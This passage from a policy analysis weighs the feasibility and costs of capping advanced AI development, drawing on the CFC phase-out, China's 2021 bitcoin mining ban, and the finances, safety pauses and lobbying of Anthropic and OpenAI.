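The costs of the CFC phase-out were also in dispute. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put them at about $2 billion a year in the United States. *The High Cost of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, estimated $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Both estimates are small compared with the EPA's estimate of the benefits. Sunstein reports that the actual cost was lower than expected because companies found cheaper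 technologies.

Magraw (2008) objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that Sunstein understates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. Governments could replace CFCs in a few industries, but greenhouse gases come from nearly the whole economy. This difference in scope is a serious concern for AI, because a low compute threshold would also cover many activities and so be closer to the Kyoto Protocol than to the CFC phase-out.

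AI also has no equivalent of the calculation that persuaded the Reagan administration. Estimating the benefits of a ban requires a probability of catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that probability. Acting alone would also be less attractive than it was for ozone. By the EPA's figures, the United States could have obtained 38% of the ozone treaty's benefits by itself. If a Chinese company could catch up with the American leaders in six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, an American pause would bring little benefit unless China joined it.

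### The factories that started making CFC-11 again

Ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere removes about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year, so scientists can estimate new emissions by comparing the measured fall in the total with that rate. If the air holds 5.5 million tonnes, it should lose 110,000 tonnes in a year. If measurements show a fall of only 55,000 tonnes, emissions must have replaced the other 55,000 tonnes. Some of these emissions are legal, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades.

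Stephen Montzka and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements from remote stations in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). They found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. A change in air circulation could have explained part of the slowdown, so the team also compared the two hemispheres. CFC-11 levels in the northern hemisphere had risen relative to those in the southern, which suggested a new source in the north. In Hawaii, CFC-11 levels rose and fell with those of other industrial gases arriving from eastern Asia.

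The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* reported that many clues soon pointed to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the worldwide increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They combined frequent measurements from the islands of Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, with computer models of the wind that showed where air with high CFC-11 levels had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase. The rest may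 have come from other parts of China or from countries too far away for these stations to detect.

China inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, and emissions fell. In a 2021 paper, Montzka and colleagues estimated that worldwide emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the increase. A companion study found a large fall in emissions from eastern China.

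The increase of 13,000 tonnes a year was less than 4% of the CFC-11 that companies sold in 1986, so the ban had not collapsed. But the cheating lasted for about five years before scientists reported it, and it happened where the old chemical was still cheaper. Scientists could detect the cheating without anyone's permission because the gas crossed borders. A secret AI training run releases no distinctive gas, so inspectors could not detect it from abroad this way.

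### Could weaker AI be the substitute?

Most people who used CFCs wanted a fixed result. A family needs its refrigerator to stay at about 4°C and would gain nothing from a coolant that could reach −100°C. The price of the coolant hardly mattered either. If a $600 refrigerator contained $1.50 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $13.50, or about 2%, to the refrigerator's price.

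Many AI customers also want a fixed result. A company that uses AI to transcribe meetings, translate manuals or answer customers' routine questions gains little from a better model once the current one does the job well. For these customers, AI below a capability threshold would be an excellent substitute for AI above it. The substitute is already on sale, whereas CFC users had to wait for new chemicals and redesign their equipment. It would also keep getting cheaper, because developers would still find ways to run permitted models with less computation.

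Other customers want an advantage over their rivals. An investment firm wants better predictions than its competitors, and a bank wants defences stronger than its attackers' tools. Weaker AI would suit these customers well enough if the limit also bound their rivals, but otherwise even a very capable permitted model could be nearly worthless to them. A refrigerator, by contrast, works just as well when a neighbour's uses illegal CFCs.

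Other customers want something that no permitted system may be able to provide. A drug company might hope for a treatment that human researchers and existing models have failed to find, and AI laboratories want systems that can take over their own research. A specialised tool may help the drug company, but such a tool may not exist for every disease. The number of customers in this position depends on the threshold.

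The analogy is weakest for the producers. DuPont expected the ban to move it from a cheap chemical that many companies could make to expensive ones that few could. A fixed capability threshold would probably have the opposite effect on the leading AI companies. If efficiency improves threefold a year, training a model at the threshold would need only 1/27 as much computation after three years. More competitors could then reach the limit, and prices would fall. DuPont also earned 98% of its revenue from other products, while a company that sells little except advanced AI would have little other revenue to rely on.

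Even so, some AI companies now favour limits, and they could benefit financially from them. A developer that no longer had to pay for ever larger training runs could earn money from its existing models for longer. Governments could increase this benefit by licensing only a few companies to train near the threshold, much as the Montreal Protocol's production limits favoured countries that already had factories. Licence holders would then have a reason to defend the ban, but also to lobby for rules that kept out safer competitors, and customers would pay more.

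## China's ban on bitcoin mining

In 2021 China, which then had the world's largest bitcoin mining industry, ordered its miners to switch off their computers. The ozone treaty had penalised countries that stayed outside it, but countries that still allowed bitcoin mining faced no similar penalty, and miners could ship their machines to any country that would accept them.

### How mining works, and why outsiders can measure it

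Bitcoin is a digital currency with a public ledger that no bank or government runs. Miners, the owners of specialised machines, compete to add a batch of payments to the ledger about every ten minutes. Each machine combines the batch with a trial number, puts the result through a fixed formula and checks whether the output falls below a target. No known method finds a winning number faster than guessing. In 2021 the winner received 6.25 new bitcoins, plus fees. The hash rate is the number of guesses that all the machines make each second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second.

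Anyone can estimate the hash rate from the ledger. After every 2,016 batches, the bitcoin software resets the difficulty of the puzzle so that batches keep arriving about ten minutes apart. A batch takes on average difficulty × 2^32 guesses, so:

hash rate ≈ difficulty × 2^32 ÷ seconds per batch

In mid-May 2021 the software set the difficulty at about 25 trillion. At 600 seconds per batch, that implies about 179 EH/s over the preceding two weeks. This total includes miners hiding from the police, because they earn nothing unless they submit their guesses, but it does not show where they are.

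### The orders of May to September 2021

China banned domestic cryptocurrency trading in 2017 but tolerated mining. On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on both to fend off financial risks, according to Reuters' *China vows to crack down on bitcoin mining, trading activities* (2021).

Provincial governments carried out the ban. Inner Mongolia banned mining that month (Fortune, 2021). On 9 June, Qinghai ordered all its mines to close, citing energy use and pollution as well as financial stability, according to Caixin's *Qinghai Province Orders Closure of All Cryptocurrency Mines* (2021). The same day, officials in Xinjiang told miners in an industrial park that housed some of the country's largest mines to shut down by 2 p.m. TechNode (2021) reported both orders.

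On Friday 18 June 2021, Sichuan ordered 26 suspected mines to close by Sunday. Most of the province's miners used hydropower, so Arab News' *China cracks down on cryptocurrency mining* (2021) took the order as a sign that the government objected to more than coal power.

The national rules came last, on 24 September, when the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, published a notice issued with ten other authorities. The notice banned new mines and required existing ones to wind down. The stated reasons were now mainly environmental: mining used a lot of energy, emitted a lot of carbon and contributed little to the economy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). A separate notice from the central bank covered trading.

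### Why electricity was the best means of enforcement

Miners can hardly hide their electricity use from the company that supplies it, even if they call their building a data centre. Sichuan ordered power companies to investigate their customers and immediately cut off any that were mining, while provincial planners tracked electricity use and reported daily, according to the South China Morning Post. Power to the province's mines reportedly stopped at midnight on the Sunday. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported a former miner's account that working groups came to check that owners had removed the machines as well as switching them off.

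Some mines in Yunnan bought electricity directly from generators, which was cheaper than paying the grid's fees. The province acted against these direct purchases. Fortune pointed out that once miners depended on the state grid, officials could easily cut them off.

Local governments had reason to enforce the ban slowly, because several had attracted miners with tax breaks and cheap power, partly to raise their growth figures. The September notice therefore made the ban on new mines one of the criteria for judging local officials' energy savings. Provinces could also expect new data centres to make up for the lost revenue, according to Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it’s for real)*.

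Mines that were still winding down had to pay an electricity surcharge, which was 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour nationally but 2 yuan in Sichuan. Commercial customers in Sichuan normally paid 0.6 to 0.8 yuan, so the surcharge there more than tripled a mine's electricity bill.

Courts also made mining riskier by refusing to enforce mining contracts. In one case, a Shanghai company sought 5.3 million yuan for mining income it had lost when a Beijing company failed to keep its machines running. The judges held the contract void because mining wasted energy and harmed the public interest. Suppliers and landlords could now cheat anyone who kept mining in secret, with little fear of a lawsuit.

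Chinese miners also had no realistic way to campaign for repeal. A government that faces elections, lawsuits and an organised lobby could use the same electricity records but would struggle to act within a month.

### How much of the industry stopped

World hash rate hit a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). One-day figures exaggerate such falls because winning guesses arrive at random, so an unlucky day can make it look as if fewer machines were running. The difficulty set in mid-July, which averages over two weeks, implies about 98 EH/s, still 45% below the early May level.

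The loss was close to China's whole share, which the Cambridge centre put at 46% in April 2021. That share had been about three-quarters in September 2019, and Rauchs (2021) stressed in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* that the sharp decline began before the crackdown. News reports in June that gave China nearly 80% were out of date. If few machines elsewhere stopped at the same time, nearly all the Chinese ones must have stopped by early July, about six weeks after the committee's announcement.

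The Cambridge centre estimates each country's share from data supplied by mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their guesses and split the rewards. The pools can see the internet address each miner connects from, and a few supply totals by location. But miners can disguise their address with a virtual private network or another proxy. In January 2022, the pools' figures gave Germany 3.06% of world mining and Ireland 1.97%, though the centre knew of no significant mining in either country.

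This weakness mattered most just after the ban. The series shows China's share at zero in July and August 2021, then at 22.29% in September. The Cambridge centre doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thought a good number had more likely kept mining behind foreign addresses until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

The centre's own figures support this explanation. China's reported hash rate rose by 30 EH/s in September, but the world total rose by only about 16, so the reported total for other countries fell by about 14. The American share fell from 35.4% to 27.7%, according to TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban* (2022). That is a loss of about 5 EH/s during a boom in American mining. Some of the machines reported as American in August were probably already in China.

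So the reported zero was wrong, but the fall in the world total shows that the shutdown was real, since disguised machines still count towards that total. In November 2021, *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining*, in the state-run Global Times, quoted an unnamed insider as saying that 80% to 90% of capacity had closed or moved abroad. That looks too high. China had about 82 EH/s in the spring (46% of the world's 179), 30 in September and about 40 in January 2022, when it was back to nearly half its spring level.

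### Where the machines went

World hash rate was back to 193.64 EH/s by 21 December 2021 and reached a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022. The ban had given foreign miners a reason to expand. The network pays out the same number of bitcoins however many machines take part, so when 45% of them stop, each remaining machine earns about 1.8 times as many (1 ÷ 0.55) once the difficulty has adjusted. A fall in the price of bitcoin, from nearly $65,000 in April to about $32,000 in late June, cancelled out this gain at first, but the price recovered that autumn.

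The United States gained the most. Its hash rate rose from 15.74 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.18 in June, 42.74 in August and 70.97 in January 2022. Its share of the network more than doubled between April and August 2021 (Mathis, 2021, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*). However, American mining was already growing faster than the rest of the network before the ban, so not all of the increase came from Chinese machines.

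Kazakhstan had cheap power and a border with Xinjiang. Its share of global bitcoin mining rose from 7.3% in May to 18.1% in August. But after repeated blackouts and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022, the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. Kazakhstan's hash rate fell from a peak of 27.31 EH/s in October to 24.79 EH/s in January.

The miners' move abroad may have defeated the ban's environmental purpose. Miners lost Sichuan's hydropower, and Kazakhstan generates most of its electricity from coal. The Cambridge centre cited research suggesting that the ban had worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint. China cut its own emissions but could not control how the machines were powered elsewhere.

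### Mining in China since the ban

More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) placed China third in the world, behind the United States and Russia. The table lists its figures after the Cambridge centre's. The two sources use different methods, so small differences between their figures mean little.

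| Period | China's share of world mining | China's hash rate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | about 80 |
| July and August 2021 | 0% reported | 0 reported |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12% | 120 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

The late-2025 figure was a rebound from about 125 EH/s earlier that year. In December, officials shut down mines in Xinjiang, and about 400,000 machines went offline, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). The quarterly fall of 20 EH/s equals 50 trillion guesses a second for each machine, about half the speed of a good 2020 model. Either many machines were old, or their owners soon restarted them somewhere else, or the count was too high. The investment company CoinShares also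 estimated a fall in China's share, to 13% in the first quarter of 2026, according to MEXC (2026).

The declines since then probably have more to do with lower profits than with enforcement. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, and miners everywhere switched off older machines. From the first quarter to the third, China's hash rate fell by 8% and the world's by 12%, though Philpot also mentions continuing enforcement in Xinjiang.

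China's miners now make more guesses than before the ban because machines have improved so much, so electricity use is a better measure of the industry's size. Bitcoin mining used about 89 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2021, or 10 gigawatts on average, and China's 46% share comes to 4.7 gigawatts. China's use in 2026 can be estimated from Russia's. Russian mines have a capacity of 2.3 to 2.7 gigawatts, according to Kommersant's *Крипта стоит на месте*, and produce about 160 EH/s, according to Hashrate Index. If Chinese machines are as efficient as Russian ones, China's 115 EH/s needs between 1.7 and 1.9 gigawatts. By that rough measure, the ban's lasting effect was to shrink the industry by about 60%, and without the ban it might well have grown.

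### Would AI data centres be easier to shut down?

China gave up fairly little money by banning bitcoin mining. In 2021 the network paid out about 330,000 new bitcoins a year. At $35,000 each, China's 46% share was worth about $5.3 billion, before miners paid for their electricity. Chinese companies that made mining machines could keep selling them abroad. AI is worth far more to the countries that lead in it. Publicly traded mining companies alone have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, Philpot reports. China also regards AI as an industry of the future, but never saw mining that way. In its September 2021 notice, the government told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, which it wanted to promote. These differences make a ban on advanced AI much harder to win.

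Power demand would help those enforcing a ban on superintelligence. Each bitcoin mining machine works independently, so 45 of them in a shed, drawing about 150 kilowatts, earn as much per machine as they would in a hall of thousands. A large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, so developers usually put them together in the kind of big data centre that Scher expects to be easy to find. Miners can also use intermittent surplus electricity because they can switch off instantly, which AI data centres cannot yet do, as a Luxor executive told Philpot. The small, scattered sites that allowed mining to continue in China would be far less useful for training a leading model, and Scher and colleagues rely on this when they exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring.

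Inspectors would have more trouble telling whether AI hardware was being used illegally. A bitcoin machine can do almost nothing except mine, so an inspector who finds one running knows what it is doing, whereas AI chips can train a forbidden model one week and run a legal chatbot the next. China met a mild version of this problem when miners rented space in ordinary data centres. In *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told data-centre operators to search their own sites and sign pledges not to mine, under threat of higher electricity prices and damage to their credit records. A similar pledge for AI would be less useful if operators could not tell which customers were breaking the law.

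AI also has no equivalent of bitcoin's hash rate, the public estimate of total mining power. Miners have to publish results to get paid, so outsiders could tell within weeks that the Chinese machines had stopped and within months that others had replaced them. An AI developer can keep a training run secret until the model is finished, or permanently. To detect one, other governments would have to rely on satellite images, power records, chip sales and informants.

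The supply of chips could help or hinder a ban on superintelligence. Nobody restricted sales of mining machines to the United States or Kazakhstan after China's ban, so miners there could buy as many as they could power. A few companies design the best AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. If the governments that control this supply joined a ban, they could stop most leakage by refusing to sell to countries outside it. If they stayed out, whoever kept building would have better access to chips. AI chips are also valuable enough to be worth moving, though they need elaborate cooling and networks wherever they are installed. A laboratory that moved would probably need longer to recover than the six months mining took.

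Bitcoin mining needs technicians to replace fans and power supplies, and any country can train them. Leading AI laboratories depend on a limited number of experienced researchers. A government can identify these researchers, and they may report a secret project. But they can also emigrate with their knowledge, and several countries would welcome them. A trained model is a set of files, so even if a government seized every chip in a laboratory, anyone who had copied the model could still run it in a rented data centre abroad.

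## Who in the AI industry would lose from a cap, and how they have responded

American AI companies can sue over a cap and campaign against it, which Bitcoin miners in China could not do when faced with the 2021 ban. Investors value two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, at more than a trillion dollars each. How much the companies would lose from a cap depends on how much of that value comes from products they already sell.

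### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so it had to publish accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. US rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but half-year figures are normally unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from people who have seen what it tells investors.

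| Company | Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic | Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Prospectus, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Company statement to investors |
| Anthropic | Annualised revenue, end of October | $81 billion | Press report that gives no source |
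| Anthropic | Market value, 3 December | $1.63 trillion | Share price |
| OpenAI | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Press reports of company figures |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, October | $50 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI | Valuation, November | $1.25 trillion | Unnamed source |

The $81 billion comes from Magyar Nemzet's *Minden korábbi rekordot megdöntött az Anthropic tőzsdei bevezetése* (2026), and the $50 billion from The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. The two companies also count revenue differently. OpenAI subtracts its partners' share of a sale before recording revenue, and it has accused Anthropic of inflating its figures by recording the full price of contracts sold through cloud providers. For example,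 if a provider sold $100 of access and kept $30, recording the full price would give $100 of revenue, while subtracting the provider's share would give $70. Anthropic's lead is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

Neither company earns much yet. Anthropic had an operating loss of only $693 million in the first half of 2026 and made an operating profit in the second quarter. Its net loss for the half was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting $2.6 billion of shares it gave its staff.

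Anthropic's share price depends on investors' expectations of its future, which change quickly. The company sold its shares at $83 in its IPO. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December, a rise of 65% in eight days. Estimates of the company's value also depend on which shares are counted. At the first day's close, it was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only shares already issued, or $1.8 trillion including those promised to staff and others, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

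Hardly any of this money is explicitly tied to a level of capability. One exception is Amazon's agreement in March 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports that $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either going public or achieving artificial general intelligence. If a ban prevented OpenAI from achieving artificial general intelligence, the company could still meet the condition by going public.

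### What a capped company would be worth

Take a company that investors value at $1.4 trillion on annual revenue of $70 billion, or 20 times its revenue. These numbers resemble OpenAI's hopes in October 2026 more than its results, since $70 billion was its target for the end of the year and its valuation came in lower. Now suppose that a cap freezes revenue, that the company keeps 20% of it as profit, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. A constant profit is worth the annual amount divided by the required return:

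$70 billion × 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = $140 billion

On these assumptions, the cap would cut the company's value by 90%. Profits would have to grow by 9% a year forever to justify the original price at the same margin ($14 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.09) = $1.4 trillion).

The assumption of flat revenue is weak, because a cap on capability does not cap sales. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. The models also improved a great deal that year, so nobody can say how much of this growth would have happened without better ones. OpenAI's price cuts are clearer evidence. It told investors that cutting the prices of its cheaper models had increased their use, and only 8.5% of ChatGPT's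 weekly users pay for it.

Suppose the capped company triples its revenue over five years by selling existing capability to more people, and revenue then stays flat. At the same 20% margin and 10% required return, the company is worth about $364 billion. If the margin rises to 30% because the company no longer pays for ever larger training runs, it is worth about $546 billion, and the loss falls from 90% to 61%. But the margin could also fall, because cheaper training would let competitors reach the cap. At a 5% margin, the company would be worth only $91 billion. Shareholders in a leading developer may therefore have more to fear from competition just below the cap than from the cap itself.

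Much of the rest of the $1.4 trillion presumably depends on models somewhat better than today's, rather than on superintelligence. A narrow ban would permit those models, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would mostly block them.

The public would lose less from a cap than shareholders in AI developers would. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, argues that most of the economic gains from AI will come from applying it rather than developing it. That is a good reason to think a country could cap development and still grow richer from AI, though the gains would go largely to the businesses that use it.

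All these estimates assume that existing models stay in use, as they would under the treaty by Scher and colleagues. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on that treaty, adds that if developers built catastrophically dangerous models before a ban, governments would have to monitor how people run them, even on small clusters of chips. Ordinary customers would therefore lose more from a late ban than from an early one.

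### Suppliers, staff and customers

Chipmakers and cloud companies have sold much of their future output to a few developers. Anthropic's disclosed computing contracts with seven suppliers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports an earlier figure of $518 billion and says the company would spend it within a year, which can hardly be right, since computing cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and its arrangement with Google runs to 2033. Spread evenly over the seven years to 2033, $637 billion is $91 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. OpenAI had earlier announced plans to spend more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure.

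If a cap stopped these developers from growing, their suppliers would be left with data centres that nobody could afford to rent, though serving existing models to more people would use some of the capacity. The suppliers would also lose as shareholders. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers of $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one. They are rich enough to oppose a cap. When Anthropic listed, Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion and Microsoft $3.8 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

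The developers employ very few people for their size. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* cites an estimate by Hill, which tracks private shares, that 96% of them held more than $1 million of the company's stock at the offer price, and about 600 held more than $100 million. A politician worried about unemployment could ignore so few workers, but they matter more as donors and voters in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based. Many other workers might welcome a cap. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

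Business customers have the least reason to fight a cap, because they would keep the products they already use and miss only future improvements. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. When Casar presented the bill, he reassured consumers that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

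### The two pauses

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. That November it said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. Its revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, but the pause began in the last month of that quarter, and a training pause affects future products more than current sales. OpenAI then raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after first seeking $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The pause was probably not the main reason for the lower valuation, because investors had also cut their estimates for Anthropic by about a quarter.

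Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It would begin pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model in January instead of November, or later if its safety work had not progressed enough. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also put new frontier releases on hold until it got better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

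Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial". He estimates that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they lead Chinese developers by six to 12 months. By his figures, the delay used up between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. However, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the speed, a company would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before, even with a six-week delay.

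Shareholders did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week training delay, adding nearly $200 billion to its market value, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares were already recovering from the previous week's slump, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise. But investors who thought the delay would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors were unlikely to have bought shares that day.

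Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary version hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. The legal version would add 360 to 540 days, making it a much more serious proposal.

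### What the companies want from the law

Amodei's proposals have become stricter. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of advanced models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. Under this proposal, regulators could block a model's release, or even its training inside the company, if the risks were unacceptable.

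That would be a strong law, but not a ban. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. OpenAI would also permit superintelligence within limits. DuPont took a similar position on CFCs until March 1988, supporting a limit but refusing to stop making them.

Some of the companies' own staff support a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, endorsed the American bill to ban superintelligence, the Los Angeles Times reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Employees who support a ban have far more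 to lose than the average petition signatory, because many hold shares in the companies they want to restrain. Judging by named endorsements, they appear to be a small minority.

Some opponents work in AI but not at the leading laboratories. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's rules would suit companies with many lawyers and shut out everyone else, and that nobody had explained how to keep the regulator in check. Casar told reporters that some in the tech industry rejected a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Companies that hold back are at a disadvantage as long as one large competitor keeps going.

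### Campaign money

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI start-ups, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025. The fund reported raising $125 million that year and supports light national rules in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Brockman, who donated personally, co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence a year later, so he evidently saw no conflict between supporting global limits and funding opposition to a state legislator who regulates AI.

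Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company had already irritated White House officials by lobbying members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Unlike the shipbuilders who quietly sent William Shearer to Geneva, Anthropic disclosed its gift.

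These sums are small compared with the possible losses. In the worked example, flat revenue would cost one company's shareholders $1.26 trillion, about ten thousand times $125 million. A ban that looked likely to pass would presumably attract much more money. When Data for Progress described the American proposal to more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026, 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Data for Progress is a progressive group, and one poll cannot show how opinion would hold up under a costly campaign. Olson's theory predicts that a few rich opponents would defeat even this much support when the supporters will not spend money on the issue.

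### Are the companies sincere?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack perplexing and replied that simple rules with thresholds would protect start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He had a point about small companies, because a start-up that builds on other people's models would never reach a frontier threshold.

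The charge is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier. Secure computing clusters and resident evaluators cost about the same regardless of a developer's revenue. If they cost $100 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend about 0.1% of its annualised revenue on them, while a challenger with $1 billion in revenue would spend 10%.

However, saanyaojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. A company that wanted rules only to protect its lead would have waited until it had one. OpenAI is more open to that suspicion, because it was the leader and would have gained from a slower race when it suggested in May 2023 that the world might limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. That does not prove bad faith, since a leader may also be the first to see the danger.

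The content of the proposals is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than their timing. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so a legal wait before using new models for research would hit Anthropic at least as hard as most rivals. A company interested only in hampering competitors would have proposed something else. Yet Anthropic would accept a 14-day wait on its own and wants 60 to 90 days for everyone, so its caution depends heavily on binding others. Both a worried company and a calculating one would behave that way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays the same comparison from Reuters.

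Legislators do not have to decide whether the companies are sincere. The companies have shown that they will accept delays of weeks without a law and might accept delays of months with one, but no leading developer has offered to give up the next generation of models permanently.

### The champions and the race with China

President Trump has been shielding AI companies from rules that some of them are asking for, whereas governments usually shield a national champion from rules it dislikes. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States led China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The next day the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down.

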